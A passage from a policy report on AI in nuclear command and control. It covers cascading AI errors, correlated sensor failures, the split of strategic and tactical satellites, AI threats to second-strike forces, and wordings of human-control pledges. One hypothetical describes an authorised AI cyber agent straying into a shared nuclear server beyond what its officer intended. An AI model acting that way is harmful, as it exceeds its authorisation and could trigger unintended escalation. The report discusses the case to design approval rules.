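3. A language model summarises the map for an intelligence assessment. It writes that missile units have left their garrison, without specifying which kind.
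4. Commanders send more drones and satellites to look for the launchers. China notices the extra surveillance and puts some of its forces on alert, which seems to confirm the original report.
5. An early-warning satellite picks up an ambiguous heat signal in the same region. Warning officers compare it with the available intelligence, as their procedures require, and find that the missiles have apparently dispersed.
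6. The assessment that reaches the President rates an attack as more likely than the sensors alone would justify. Nobody on the call knows about the snow.

Shanahan calls this kind of spread a cascading effect. He expects automation bias, which is trusting a machine's output more than the evidence warrants, to worsen it when people are short of time. An enemy could also cause the first error deliberately, with altered data or a faked recording of a political leader. Nuclear decision-makers may not know that AI has shaped the information they see, and this is the hardest part to regulate.

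A rule confined to NC3 would apply at steps 5 and 6, where the satellite worked and the officers followed their procedures. The mistakes happened earlier, in systems with a conventional purpose. Extending the rule to those systems would cover much of military intelligence. A narrower alternative would regulate the information, for example by requiring every report to keep its confidence score and a note of the model's involvement as it is passed on.

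There is no public record of an AI error completing such a path. In 2026, a false report about a Chinese ship's cargo got through the early steps before officials stopped the boarding operation, which shows that those steps can happen in a real organisation. Whether the later steps would follow is a matter of judgement, because nuclear warning has checks that a boarding operation lacks.

An AI error can also distort the other side's decision. Klare and Liang imagine planning software that proposes strikes on an enemy's conventional command posts. Poor code or incomplete training data could cause it to underweight the fact that some of those posts also serve nuclear forces. The resulting strike would be what Acton calls an incidental attack. The AI would have influenced the enemy's nuclear decision without having any role in its own country's nuclear command.

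Shanahan returned to the subject at a Washington event in September 2026. In his *Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Operations* (2026), he said the most consequential risks may come from AI changing the information environment around a nuclear decision, meaning everything that shapes what commanders believe to be true. He also warned of faster decision cycles and of AI that increasingly acts on people's behalf. The argument is persuasive about where to look for risks, but it makes nuclear AI harder to separate from conventional military AI, because an information environment has no obvious boundary.

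### Two illustrative calculations

Even very accurate conventional military software could burden nuclear warning, as the simple calculation below shows. Its numbers are invented and describe no real system.

Imagine a model that examines 10,000 images a day and raises a false alarm on 0.01% of them:

10,000 × 0.0001 = 1 false alarm a day, or 365 a year.

Analysts catch nearly all of these but pass on 1%:

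365 × 0.01 = 3.65, or about four a year that reach nuclear warning.

The model is right 99.99% of the time on harmless images, but its mistakes still reach warning officers about once a quarter. If the armed forces used it on ten times as many images, officers would receive about 36 false alerts a year unless the model or the analysts improved. Even at the original volume, if a real attack preparation occurred once in ten years and always triggered an alert that reached the officers, only about one in 37 alerts would be genuine. Officers might learn to dismiss them, which is the opposite of automation bias and could be just as dangerous. Shanahan says he is equally wary of people who habitually disregard machines.

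The calculation spreads the errors evenly over the year, but they would probably cluster in a crisis, when forces move in unusual ways and the images differ from the model's training data. Four false alerts in one tense week would be much worse than four in a quiet year. Warning officers would not act on an image report alone, however, so each false alert would be a false input to an assessment, which is much less serious than a false warning of attack.

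That protection comes from the requirement for two independent sensors, usually infrared and radar, and the second calculation tests it. Suppose each sensor wrongly indicates an attack in one of every 1,000 ambiguous cases. If their errors are independent, the chance that both are wrong in the same case is

0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001, or one in a million.

Now suppose that one AI model interprets the data from both sensors, and that a tenth of each sensor's errors come from the model and therefore strike both at once. The chance of a joint error is then

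(0.1 × 0.001) + (0.0009 × 0.0009) ≈ 0.0001, or about one in 10,000.

The first term covers shared errors, and the second covers the remaining coincidental ones. Joint errors are now about a hundred times more common, although neither sensor performs any worse. With 1,000 ambiguous cases a year, the expected interval between joint errors falls from 1,000 years to about ten. Even if the sensors shared only 1% of their errors, joint errors would be about eleven times as common as with full independence.

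Two separate models can also share errors if engineers train them on the same material. Klare and Liang note that there is hardly any real data on nuclear operations, so developers would have to rely on simulations. A model trained on thousands of simulated surprise attacks might learn warning signs that mean little in reality, and a second model trained on the same simulations might learn them too. An enemy who tampered with the training data could mislead both.

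The real proportion of shared errors is unknown, and a good model might partly offset them by reducing each sensor's own error rate. To offset them fully in this example, each sensor's error rate would have to fall roughly a hundredfold. To address the problem, a rule could require the two sensors to use independent software and training data. Foreign inspectors would struggle to verify compliance, but a government could impose the rule on itself without first deciding whether the sensors were nuclear or conventional.

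### Separating the hardware

The most direct response to entanglement is to build separate systems. The United States is doing this for its protected communications satellites, an important part of nuclear command. Wilson and Rumbaugh (2023) describe the change in *Reversal of nuclear-conventional entanglement in outer space*.

The current satellites, Milstar and AEHF, carry messages for both nuclear and conventional forces. They can send slow signals designed to get through during a nuclear war, for example to missile crews and submarines, or much faster signals to conventional ships and aircraft. The Pentagon plans to replace them with two programmes. Evolved Strategic Satcom (ESS) will serve national leaders and nuclear forces, with enough capacity for launch orders and voice conferences. Protected Tactical Satcom (PTS) will serve conventional forces at nearly 20 times the data rate. Terminals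 designed for one system will not receive messages from the other.

Supporters argued that separation would make an attacker's intentions clear, because a strike on a tactical satellite would look like conventional war and a strike on a strategic one would be an unmistakable nuclear threat. But separation also makes the tactical satellite a more tempting target, since an attacker no longer risks a nuclear response by striking it. In terms of Acton's two options, separation reduces the consequences of an attack on the conventional system but makes that attack more likely. General John Hyten of the US Air Force accepted this possibility in testimony to Congress in 2016, but said it had to be weighed against the lower risk to nuclear warning and command satellites.

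The benefit also depends on the enemy knowing which satellite is which and believing it. An attacker who hit a strategic satellite by mistake could cause a worse crisis than one who hit a shared satellite. One analyst proposed publicly identifying the nuclear satellites, in effect "painting red" those satellites.

Senior Pentagon officials repeatedly rejected separation between 2010 and 2016 because of its cost. A study that the Air Force's space command began in 2015 recommended it despite a projected 18% higher life-cycle cost, but the officials rejected that recommendation too. Supporters had argued that simpler satellites would save money, partly because the tactical ones would not need protection against nuclear effects. But estimates from the 1990s, which left out some related expenses, put physical hardening at only 1% to 8% of a satellite's cost.

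The split went ahead anyway. Congress had given the armed services more control over their purchases, and between 2017 and 2019 the Air Force gradually turned one programme into two in its budget documents. Wilson and Rumbaugh conclude that bureaucratic changes explain the outcome better than any strategic decision. They find no point at which the Pentagon's central leadership approved the split.

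Space Systems Command, which buys satellites for the US Space Force, has awarded Boeing $2.8 billion for the first two ESS satellites, with options for two more. The first launch is due in 2031 and initial service by 2032, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Boeing picked to build four SATCOM satellites for strategic communications* (2025). A further $287 million contract covers planning software for the satellites. Space Systems Command's announcement of that contract, *Space Force advances Evolved Strategic SATCOM with Mission Planning Phase 3 award*, describes ESS as a means for national leaders to control US forces around the world, so it may not be purely nuclear either.

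A rule on AI could still use ESS as an unusually clear case, because officials could name its satellites, terminals and software as nuclear with few exceptions. But ESS mainly carries decisions and orders. The split leaves out missile-warning satellites, where AI could affect what leaders believe. Those would also be much harder to separate, because a satellite detects the heat of a rocket engine whatever warhead the missile carries, so two fleets would have to watch the same launches. The cost is hard to guess, because GAO, Congress's auditor, finds that the Pentagon has no reliable estimate even for the missile-warning and tracking satellites it is now buying.

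Russia and China have their own reasons to refuse separation. Russia would find it expensive. According to the 2017 volume, China has discovered that mixing its nuclear and conventional forces helps protect the conventional ones, although it did not mix them for that purpose. Separation could also be awkward for the branch of the Chinese military that operates both nuclear and conventional land-based missiles.

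Even complete physical separation would not stop the error in the snow example, because an analyst can copy a false report from a conventional network to a nuclear one or repeat it on the telephone. Klare and Liang propose instead to separate early warning from the systems that authorise nuclear use, and to require a person to translate the output of one into the input of the other. This would prevent a software fault from leading directly to a launch order, but it would protect less against a false report that the person believed.

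### The case that the danger is overstated

Sceptics can argue strongly from what armed forces are actually doing. In 2026 Scharre and Depp described nuclear operations as a low priority in the Pentagon's adoption of AI, and in 2025 Shanahan himself had found no sign of plans to put AI directly into nuclear command. Published opinion may also be lopsided. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) reports a chatbot search of recent publications, which found that the prevailing view of AI in nuclear weapons systems was negative among non-military writers. The article itself describes opportunities in planning and predictive maintenance. The Heritage Foundation goes further, titling its piece *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*.

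The public evidence fits the claim that AI stays out of launch decisions, but the broader claim that it stays out of nuclear systems is weaker. Northrop Grumman's work on machine learning to reduce false missile tracks is part of early warning, which US doctrine includes in nuclear command. In March 2025 the head of US Strategic Command, General Anthony Cotton, told senators that the command "will use AI/ML to enable and accelerate decision-making", while keeping AI subordinate to human authority. By September 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* was describing integration as already under way.

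None of this refutes Scharre and Depp, because a low priority is compatible with some activity. Their claim is also consistent with Shanahan's main argument. He expects indirect influence to come from intelligence analysis and planning, the areas they name as the Pentagon's actual focus, and he considers AI's spread into such neighbouring systems "all but certain". Scharre and Depp add that the Pentagon used AI for both intelligence analysis and planning in the war with Iran.

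The sceptics have a stronger case about the size of the danger. Nuclear warning has long involved false signals and bad intelligence, and Shanahan accepts that some effects of AI may not differ much from those of older technology. Better software might also catch errors that people miss. Nobody outside government can say how often AI-derived material enters assessments for nuclear commanders, or how often someone corrects it first. If analysts recorded each use of AI in those assessments, governments could at least count the cases and compare AI errors with human ones.

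## Conventional AI that can threaten nuclear forces, from 2018

Conventional military AI can affect a nuclear decision without sharing a satellite, network or report with nuclear forces. Software that finds mobile missile launchers could make a rival doubt that its missiles would survive an attack, even if the software ran on an isolated computer that no nuclear planner had used.

A second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Counterforce attacks try to remove that ability by destroying or disabling nuclear weapons or the systems that command them. The attacker may use nuclear warheads, conventional warheads or computer code.

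### The argument in 2018 and 2019

The argument took its modern form in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (2018), by Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn of RAND. They held workshops with nuclear and AI specialists, looked ahead to 2040, and concluded that AI could undermine deterrence without controlling a weapon, because it might make an opponent's missiles easier to track and target. The specialists disagreed about whether the software would ever be good enough to do this. But Geist and Lohn thought the effect on nuclear strategy would depend at least as much on what opponents believed about the technology as on what it could do.

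In *A Stable Nuclear Future* (2019), Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green described three ways automation could affect nuclear stability: AI in nuclear command, uncrewed vehicles that carry nuclear weapons, and conventional AI. They explained that second-strike forces survive largely because an attacker struggles to find mobile missiles and submarines and to follow them until a weapon arrives. Machine learning could search much more sensor data for these missiles and submarines, and autonomous vessels could shadow the submarines. But a disarming strike needs real-time locations, and they thought this would limit what better analysis could achieve.

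They also wrote that a country that falls far behind in conventional automation may rely more on nuclear weapons, even if nobody is targeting its nuclear forces. They expected the states most worried about their second-strike capability to be the most willing to accept risky automation in their own nuclear systems. If that is right, the states that most fear conventional AI will also find it hardest to accept limits on AI in nuclear command.

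### From better tracking to nuclear use

In *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk*, SIPRI (2025), the Stockholm peace research institute, extends the argument to nuclear use. When one state gets better at finding and hitting another's mobile missiles, submarines or command posts, the other state's leaders begin to fear that they could lose their means of retaliation. In peacetime they may build more weapons or adopt launch on warning, which means firing once sensors report an attack, before any warhead lands. In a crisis they may send missile trucks out of their bases to hide.

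Both responses carry risks. Launch on warning leaves only minutes to recognise a false alarm, and Acton warned that a rival may misread the dispersal. Leaders may accidentally respond to an attack that never happened, or strike pre-emptively because they expect to lose their weapons if they wait. SIPRI adds that the state with the better software may become more willing to strike nuclear forces.

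Several things could stop this chain of events. The tracking may not work, or the threatened state may have so many weapons that it could lose most of them and still retaliate. Its leaders may choose calmer remedies, such as decoys or more submarines. SIPRI notes that China and India typically store warheads away from their launchers in peacetime, so a launch would take longer and there would be more time to discover a false alarm. But the chain can start even if the tracking doesn't work, because leaders who wrongly believe that a rival can find all their missiles may still disperse them.

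There is suggestive evidence that American conventional weapons are affecting China's nuclear posture. SIPRI thinks concern about these weapons, which it expects to become more autonomous, is probably one factor behind China's nuclear build-up. In another SIPRI study, *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) report that the United States sees China's new missile silos as a sign of a move towards launch on warning. A retired officer of China's missile force has said that it could retaliate before an enemy's weapons landed. But Su and colleagues say that AI has no direct link so far to the early-warning systems that such a posture needs. Accurate missiles and missile defences would give China reason to worry even without machine learning.

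The war between India and Pakistan in May 2025 shows how hard it is to isolate AI's contribution. India fired BrahMos cruise missiles, which reportedly used AI for guidance and target recognition, at an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister said the country had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. The time was that short because the missile was supersonic and travelled a short distance, so Pakistan would have had no more time if it had been guided without AI.

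### What it takes to find every launcher

Governments don't publish how often they find missile submarines or mobile launchers, so outsiders don't know the current detection rate for either. The best-known public record for mobile missiles comes from the 1991 Gulf War. The US Air Force's own survey after the war found no indisputable proof that its aircraft had destroyed any of Iraq's mobile Scud launchers, despite a large effort to hunt them. Sensors and software are much better now, but the result shows how much harder it is to destroy a moving launcher than a building.

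Part of the difficulty is that the target moves. A truck travelling at 40 kilometres an hour can be 20 kilometres away after half an hour, so an attacker with a half-hour-old image must search a circle of about 1,260 square kilometres. If the image is only five minutes old, the circle shrinks to about 35 square kilometres. A model that recognises trucks perfectly is therefore of limited use if the satellite passes once an hour, or if the missile takes half an hour to arrive and cannot correct its course.

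The attacker also has to succeed against nearly every launcher at once. The table uses invented forces of 20 and 200 launchers and assumes that each attack succeeds or fails independently of the others.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Chance of destroying all 20 | Chance of destroying all 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | about 1 in 1.4 billion |
| 95% | 36% | about 1 in 28,500 |
| 99% | 82% | 13% |

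An improvement from 90% to 99% would be a disaster for the small force, but the large one would probably still keep a couple of launchers. SIPRI similarly judges that large and varied arsenals will probably stay relatively secure in the near term, while smaller ones, such as those of India, North Korea and Pakistan, may become more vulnerable.

However, the independence assumption overstates how safe the large force is. If all 200 crews hide in the same kind of tunnel and a model can detect the entrances, the attacker could find most of them at once. Missile defences increase the risk to both forces, because an attacker who hopes to shoot down a few surviving missiles does not need a perfect first strike. The United States announced a large expansion of its missile defences, the Golden Dome, in January 2025.

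The number of submarines an attacker needs to find can be very small. Britain has four missile submarines and aims to keep at least one at sea at all times, so on some days a single boat may carry its entire second-strike capability. A House of Lords committee acknowledged in 2023 that AI could threaten such forces.

Published warnings that AI could expose submarines and mobile missiles do not establish that anyone can find them. Su and colleagues describe a 2024 report from Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, which argued that AI, new sensors and autonomous vehicles could expose US submarines. The report proposed mobile land-based missiles as a backup. Su and colleagues also cite researchers at China's Tsinghua University, who wrote in 2018 that China and Russia increasingly feared AI would let the United States track mobile launchers. The proposed American backup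 is therefore the same kind of weapon that China and Russia reportedly feared AI would expose. Both warnings may be right, but neither includes a detection rate, and each is better evidence of what planners fear than of what sensors can do.

Any change is also likely to be gradual. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) argues that how fast armed forces can absorb AI matters more than how fast AI improves. An intelligence service needs satellites, data links, trained analysts and weapons on call before a better model helps it destroy a truck.

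### Attackers without nuclear weapons

A country without nuclear weapons can threaten another country's nuclear forces with conventional ones. According to Su and colleagues, Ukraine damaged Russian early-warning radars, early-warning aircraft and strategic bombers in 2024 and 2025 with drones that used AI for navigation and target recognition. It is unclear how much the AI contributed, because people also steered many of the drones.

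Russia revised its nuclear doctrine in November 2024. The new text lists drones, along with aircraft and missiles, among the aerospace attacks that could lead to nuclear use, and it covers aggression by a non-nuclear state supported by a nuclear one. But Russia has not answered any of the Ukrainian strikes with nuclear weapons. This is important evidence against the theory that states escalate when they fear for their nuclear forces, although Russia's arsenal is very large and the strikes came nowhere near disarming it.

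Su and colleagues expect such weapons to appeal to other countries with limited means. They also suggest that US allies such as Japan may develop cyber and electronic attacks on an opponent's nuclear command if those allies lose confidence in American protection. An agreement among nuclear-armed states would not bind any of these countries.

### Disabling missiles before launch

"Left of launch" is military jargon for stopping a missile before it takes off, for example by hacking its command network or jamming the signals it needs. Su and colleagues say AI could make such cyber operations more effective, though they cite no case where it has.

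Little is publicly known about such operations, even those without AI. The New York Times reported in 2017 that President Obama had ordered more cyber and electronic attacks on North Korea's missile programme, but outsiders could not show that the attacks had caused any of its test failures. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* mentions two better-known operations, both against Iran. Stuxnet, a virus that sabotaged uranium centrifuges, is allegedly linked to the United States and Israel, and the US government has acknowledged using cyber capabilities in its 2025 strikes on Iranian nuclear sites. These operations show that states will use cyberattacks against a nuclear programme, but Iran had no nuclear weapons, so they are not evidence that anyone has disabled a working nuclear force.

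Lindsay (2019), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*, thought states had strong incentives to break into nuclear command systems, for intelligence in peacetime and for counterforce in war. He also stressed how difficult it is to gain remote access to such a system and keep control of it in secret. AI has become much better at finding software flaws since he wrote, so this may be easier now. An attacker with a skilled model still needs a way into networks that may have no connection to the internet, and cannot rehearse on the real target without risking discovery.

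Fear of such an attack can shape nuclear policy whether or not the attack would work. North Korea's 2022 law on nuclear forces calls for an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if an attack endangers the command system, so an operation meant to prevent a launch could cause one.

### What players did in a wargame

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports a wargame that tested how people respond to this fear. Its 580 players came from government, the armed forces, industry and universities. They formed 115 teams, each leading an imaginary nuclear-armed state through a crisis with a nuclear rival. Teams received written intelligence on whether their own nuclear command system had a cyber vulnerability and whether they had an exploit, meaning a prepared way to attack the rival's system. This information varied between teams so that the researchers could compare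 how they behaved.

There were three competing predictions. Uncertainty about the technology might lead players to strike first, or it might make them cautious. The third was that certainty might be dangerous, because players who trusted their own cyber weapons would attack the rival's nuclear forces.

The games did not support the first prediction. Schneider and colleagues found that fear of cyber vulnerabilities created no immediate incentive for pre-emptive nuclear use. In the first of two scenarios, 38 of the 115 teams raised their nuclear alert level and none used a nuclear weapon. In the second, 79 of 97 teams raised their alert level and nine used nuclear weapons. This increase does not measure the effect of cyber vulnerabilities, because teams with and without them played both scenarios.

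The researchers worried more about the confidence of teams that held exploits. These teams were inclined towards aggressive counterforce campaigns, which could provoke an unintended nuclear response. To a lesser extent, vulnerable teams tended to let lower-level commanders launch on their own authority or to automate the response, which could make an accident more likely.

These results weaken the argument that fear of conventional AI would lead to a deliberate first strike, but they strengthen two other concerns. A model that seems to locate every missile truck could encourage its owner to attack them, much as an exploit did in the game. The threatened state might also automate its response, which pledges of human control are supposed to prevent.

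The evidence has limits. The game had only two moves and no opposing team to react. No umpire ruled on whether an action succeeded, so players never faced the results of a failed attack. Some players were students, and no real cities were at stake. The vulnerability in the game was a hidden fault in a command system, and leaders might behave differently if they thought a rival was watching their missiles move.

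### A rule by consequence

One response is to limit any AI that endangers another state's ability to retaliate, whoever owns it and whatever its official purpose. This rule would cover the launcher-hunting model, autonomous submarine trackers and hacking tools, all of which a rule on nuclear command leaves out. It addresses the danger most directly, but its scope would be hard to limit.

The equipment has too many other uses, such as finding supply convoys. A navy that hunts submarines to protect its aircraft carriers uses the same sonar and models whether or not a submarine carries nuclear missiles, and it may not be able to tell which kind it has found. The rule would also cover satellites, data links and precise conventional missiles, because a tracking model poses no threat without them. Perry World House makes the related point that the military consequences of AI arise through organisations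 rather than individual models.

The consequence also depends on the target. A drone fleet that could cripple North Korea's small arsenal might barely affect Russia's, so the same software would be legal against Russia but illegal against North Korea. Its legal status could also change if the target country built more missiles. If the rule depended on what the threatened state feared, that state could object to almost any surveillance.

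Russia's strategic bombers can carry nuclear weapons, but they have also fired many conventional missiles at Ukrainian cities. A ban on AI-guided attacks on nuclear forces would require Ukraine to spare these bombers or attack them with less accurate weapons, and it is hard to imagine any government agreeing to that.

A narrower version could restrict conduct that has few conventional uses, such as the exercises against stand-ins for mobile nuclear missiles discussed earlier. Cold War analysts proposed sea areas where navies would not hunt missile submarines, and a modern version could keep autonomous trackers out of them. The superpowers never agreed to such areas, which would have shown each side roughly where to look for the other's submarines. SIPRI suggests training for people who use military AI, cross-checks between sources, hotlines and notifications, rather than a ban. None of these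 measures requires a list of threatening systems.

### A rule by target

Another option is to specify targets that AI must not attack. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai each proposed such limits in September 2026, in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. Both had taken part in a US-Chinese dialogue on AI and national security that Brookings and Tsinghua University have convened since 2019.

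According to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, Sisson wants only humans to have authority to initiate AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang wants red lines against AI that attacks nuclear command systems autonomously or decides by itself to use nuclear weapons, and added protection for infrastructure such as energy, finance and healthcare. Neither the US nor the Chinese government had publicly endorsed the proposals when they appeared.

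Both proposals restrict the attacks a machine may start against command systems but leave a human free to order the same attacks. Sisson argues that an autonomous system could malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control, and that the victim might be unable to tell an accident from an ordered attack. Governments would concede much less under these proposals than under Acton's norm against any cyber interference with command systems, so they may find them easier to accept. The proposals also protect less, since Ukraine's drone strikes would remain legal because people ordered them. Software that finds missile trucks would remain legal too, because a truck is a weapon and not a command system.

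The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review said attacks on nuclear command and warning systems could justify a nuclear response. Russia's doctrine includes a similar threat about sites that its nuclear forces need to retaliate. Neither country publishes a list of these systems and sites, so a rule would have to work without one.

The attacker therefore has to know which networks are nuclear. Suppose an officer authorises an AI agent to disable the communications of a coastal air-defence brigade. The agent breaks into a server that also relays messages to a nuclear missile brigade, and nothing on the server identifies it as nuclear. A human initiated the operation, but nobody decided to attack nuclear command. Sisson's rule would need to specify whether the officer has to approve the whole operation or each system the agent attacks.

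The defender could mark its nuclear networks, as one analyst proposed for satellites, but the marks would show spies where to look, and a government could also mark conventional networks to shield them. The attacker could instead use its own intelligence, which would be least reliable for the shared systems where mistakes matter most. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, a 2026 article by Schneider, suggests that highly centralised command nodes can give an attacker a reason to escalate deliberately, while entangled and complex networks make unintended escalation more likely. A rule based on targets works better for the central nodes, because a government is more likely to know what they are. It is weakest for sprawling networks, where an agent might enter nuclear systems by accident.

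A more workable version would list what an agent may attack and require it to stop for new approval before touching anything else. The officer would not need a complete map of the other country's nuclear networks, and the agent would have to pause at the unexpected server. This would not help if the shared server was already on the list, because the officer might approve the attack without knowing what else the server did. Still, either government could adopt the practice alone.

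A rival could not check whether anyone was complying. The victim of an intrusion would see much the same traces whether a person had chosen the target or an AI agent had attacked it without orders, so a government that had ordered the attack could blame its software. Jiang's proposed hotline would let a government say that an attack was an accident, but the other side would have to decide within minutes whether to believe it.

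## Human control of the launch decision and what each wording covers, from 2021

Rules about targets or consequences require someone to work out which systems are nuclear. Under the narrowest rule on nuclear AI, a human, not a machine, must make any decision to use nuclear weapons. This rule largely avoids the problem because it applies to a single act. American officials, and later other governments, have put it in writing many times since 2021. Their texts look similar, but some cover only the decision, while others also cover the warnings and intelligence behind it.

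### How the wording developed

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, created by Congress and chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, published its final report in March 2021. The report advised the US government to affirm that "only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons" and to seek similar commitments from Russia and China. "Employment" is the military term for use.

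Chris McGuire worked for the commission and then at the White House. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a 2026 podcast interview, he says people misstate the recommendation as "no AI in NC3", which he calls "profoundly wrong". He thinks AI has to be used throughout NC3 and expects it to help greatly with early warning and detection. He would keep it out of the decision to use nuclear weapons, because the first such use in war since 1945 could lead to events that no government wants. He acknowledges that the President would have a very stressful few minutes, but says the United States has planned extensively for an attack that kills its leaders, so handing the decision to a machine would add a lot of risk for little benefit.

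McGuire recalls suggesting a statement on human control of the launch decision at the White House in mid-2021. Defence officials found the idea weird and asked why anyone would let AI make the decision. By his account, a sentence on it slipped into the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the main public statement of US nuclear policy, almost because those officials had more important things to argue about.

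That sentence covers more than the decision to use nuclear weapons. Its promise is to keep a human involved in "all actions critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" to begin or end nuclear use. But it doesn't exclude AI from working alongside that person, so it is compatible with the AI-assisted warning that McGuire favours.

France, the United Kingdom and the United States made almost the same promise in their 2022 UN working paper, but referred to "sovereign decisions" instead of the President's decisions. Shanahan points out that the paper does not mention AI. The three governments described human control as a long-standing policy, regardless of which technology might threaten it. The US State Department later dropped the same wording from its 2023 Political Declaration on military AI.

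About 60 countries, but not China, endorsed the Seoul Blueprint for Action at a conference on military AI in September 2024. The blueprint repeated the call, made a year earlier, for human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and executing nuclear decisions. In October 2024 a White House framework on AI in national security barred US agencies from using AI to remove the human from those actions.

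The statement that Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made in November 2024 was shorter. It affirmed the need to maintain "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" but did not mention informing or executing that decision. Pranay Vaddi, the senior arms-control official on Biden's National Security Council, told ChinaTalk that the United States had worked for a couple of years to get the statement. He calls it much simpler and less expansive than the American policy. He would not call it an agreement, and described it only as the same sentence in both governments' accounts of a meeting. But McGuire notes that Chinese officials rarely commit to anything on nuclear policy, and Scharre and Depp described the statement to War on the Rocks (2026) as a "valuable first step".

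India has also chosen the narrow wording. On 19 October 2026, Manish Tewari, a member of its parliament, told the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee that "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans" (News India Times, 2026). Tewari acknowledged that AI in nuclear command and control, the subject of General Assembly resolution 80/23, raises "real questions", but the principle he endorsed does not resolve them.

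Russia's position is less clear. *AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (Saltini, 2023) reports on confidential discussions among experts from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. It found that all five states accept the idea of keeping humans in the loop, although it was unclear how far they meant the same thing by it. Disagreements about what counts as human control have continued since. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) notes that Russia, unlike the other four, has made no public pledge. A Russian expert's agreement in a closed meeting is much weaker evidence of Russia's position than a government statement.

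### What Congress has added

Congress took a slightly different approach in section 1638 of the defence authorization act for fiscal 2025, which became law in December 2024. The section declares that AI should not compromise "the integrity of nuclear safeguards". The full text, in AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, applies this to how weapons function and to the checks that an order really comes from the command authorities. It also protects the principle of "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" on nuclear use.

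A positive action is something a person has to do, such as turning a key. Without this requirement, a machine could launch unless somebody stopped it, and its owner could still claim that a human had been in control. Vaddi thinks the phrase goes further than the Nuclear Posture Review or the US-Chinese statement. He reads it as implying that a commander who carries out the President's order must also make a human decision.

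Section 1638 allows many uses of AI and lists opportunities in early-warning networks, planning and the modelling of nuclear weapons. Encode, an advocacy group that helped to develop the provision, presents this as intentional. In *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, it says the policy allows AI in early warning and strategic communications while people keep judgement over nuclear use. The section is a statement of policy that uses the word "should" and creates no inspection or penalty.

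The fiscal 2026 act seems to have added little. LawAI, a legal research organisation, lists the act's notable AI provisions, and none concerns nuclear launch.

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft for fiscal 2027 with a stronger rule, which would prohibit the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) traces the idea to a bipartisan proposal from 2023. The ban is largely based on Democratic text, which the committee's Republican majority accepted. The draft otherwise urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and military AI, so even people who want much more AI in the armed forces can apparently accept a limit at the launch decision.

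The committee did not accept a wider limit. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had introduced a separate bill that, according to the Arms Control Association, would have banned AI from the targeting of nuclear weapons. Part of that bill, the U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), instead requires a very senior Pentagon official to approve in writing any AI used to select nuclear targets or carry out a nuclear launch. The official would first have to ensure that the Pentagon had tested the system realistically, documented its known weaknesses and given operators a way to override it. The same procedure applies to AI that recommends targets for lethal conventional attacks, so it would cover the launcher-hunting model, use (d), whether or not anyone called the model nuclear. An approval requirement can cover this much because it doesn't force the armed forces to give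 anything up.

### Which American texts still stand

Section 1638 is still law in December 2026, but Congress has not enacted the Senate committee's ban because it has been slow to finish the fiscal 2027 act. A Senate vote to begin debate failed by 50 to 46 on 14 July, short of the 60 votes needed. The House passed its own version a week later by 219 to 206. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* mentions a programme for reporting AI incidents among the House bill's technology provisions, but no ban on AI in launch decisions. The committee's ban may therefore have to survive negotiations between the two chambers.

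Those negotiations were still unfinished in mid-November. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called the act's future uncertain after Democrats won both chambers. Senator Tim Kaine expected it to "get resolved at the same time" as the Pentagon's budget, according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*.

A new president can change the executive texts without Congress, and the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review was issued by the Biden administration. Vaddi says that a Pentagon spokesperson confirmed in 2026 that a human must remain in the loop for any decision to employ nuclear weapons, and that nobody was considering a change. This shows that the narrow rule is still US policy, but not that the Trump administration also accepts the broader promise, which covers actions that inform the decision.

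The status of the October 2024 framework is unclear. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order that had led to it and told officials to review the policies made under that order. The Seoul Blueprint, the working paper and the US-Chinese statement were never binding. Section 1638 is therefore the only American text on the subject with the force of law. It covers the execution of the President's decisions but does not require a human role in the work that informs them.

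### Testing the two wordings

The narrow wording, "the decision to use nuclear weapons", covers the moment when someone with authority chooses to use them. The broad wording, "all actions critical to informing and executing" that decision, also covers some of what happens before and after it. The table applies both wordings to the five example uses. "Covered" means a human has to be involved or in control, not that the wording bans AI.

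| Use | Narrow wording | Broad wording |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Software that authorises a launch | Covered | Covered |
| (b) A model that classifies early-warning signals | Not covered | Covered |
| (c) A language model that summarises intelligence for nuclear planners | Not covered | Depends on the meaning of "critical" |
| (d) Image recognition that finds mobile missile launchers for conventional strikes | Not covered | Not covered, unless nuclear decision-makers also rely on the results |
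| (e) Maintenance scheduling for missile forces | Not covered | Probably not covered |

Both wordings clearly cover launch authorisation by software, use (a), because they reserve the decision to launch for humans.

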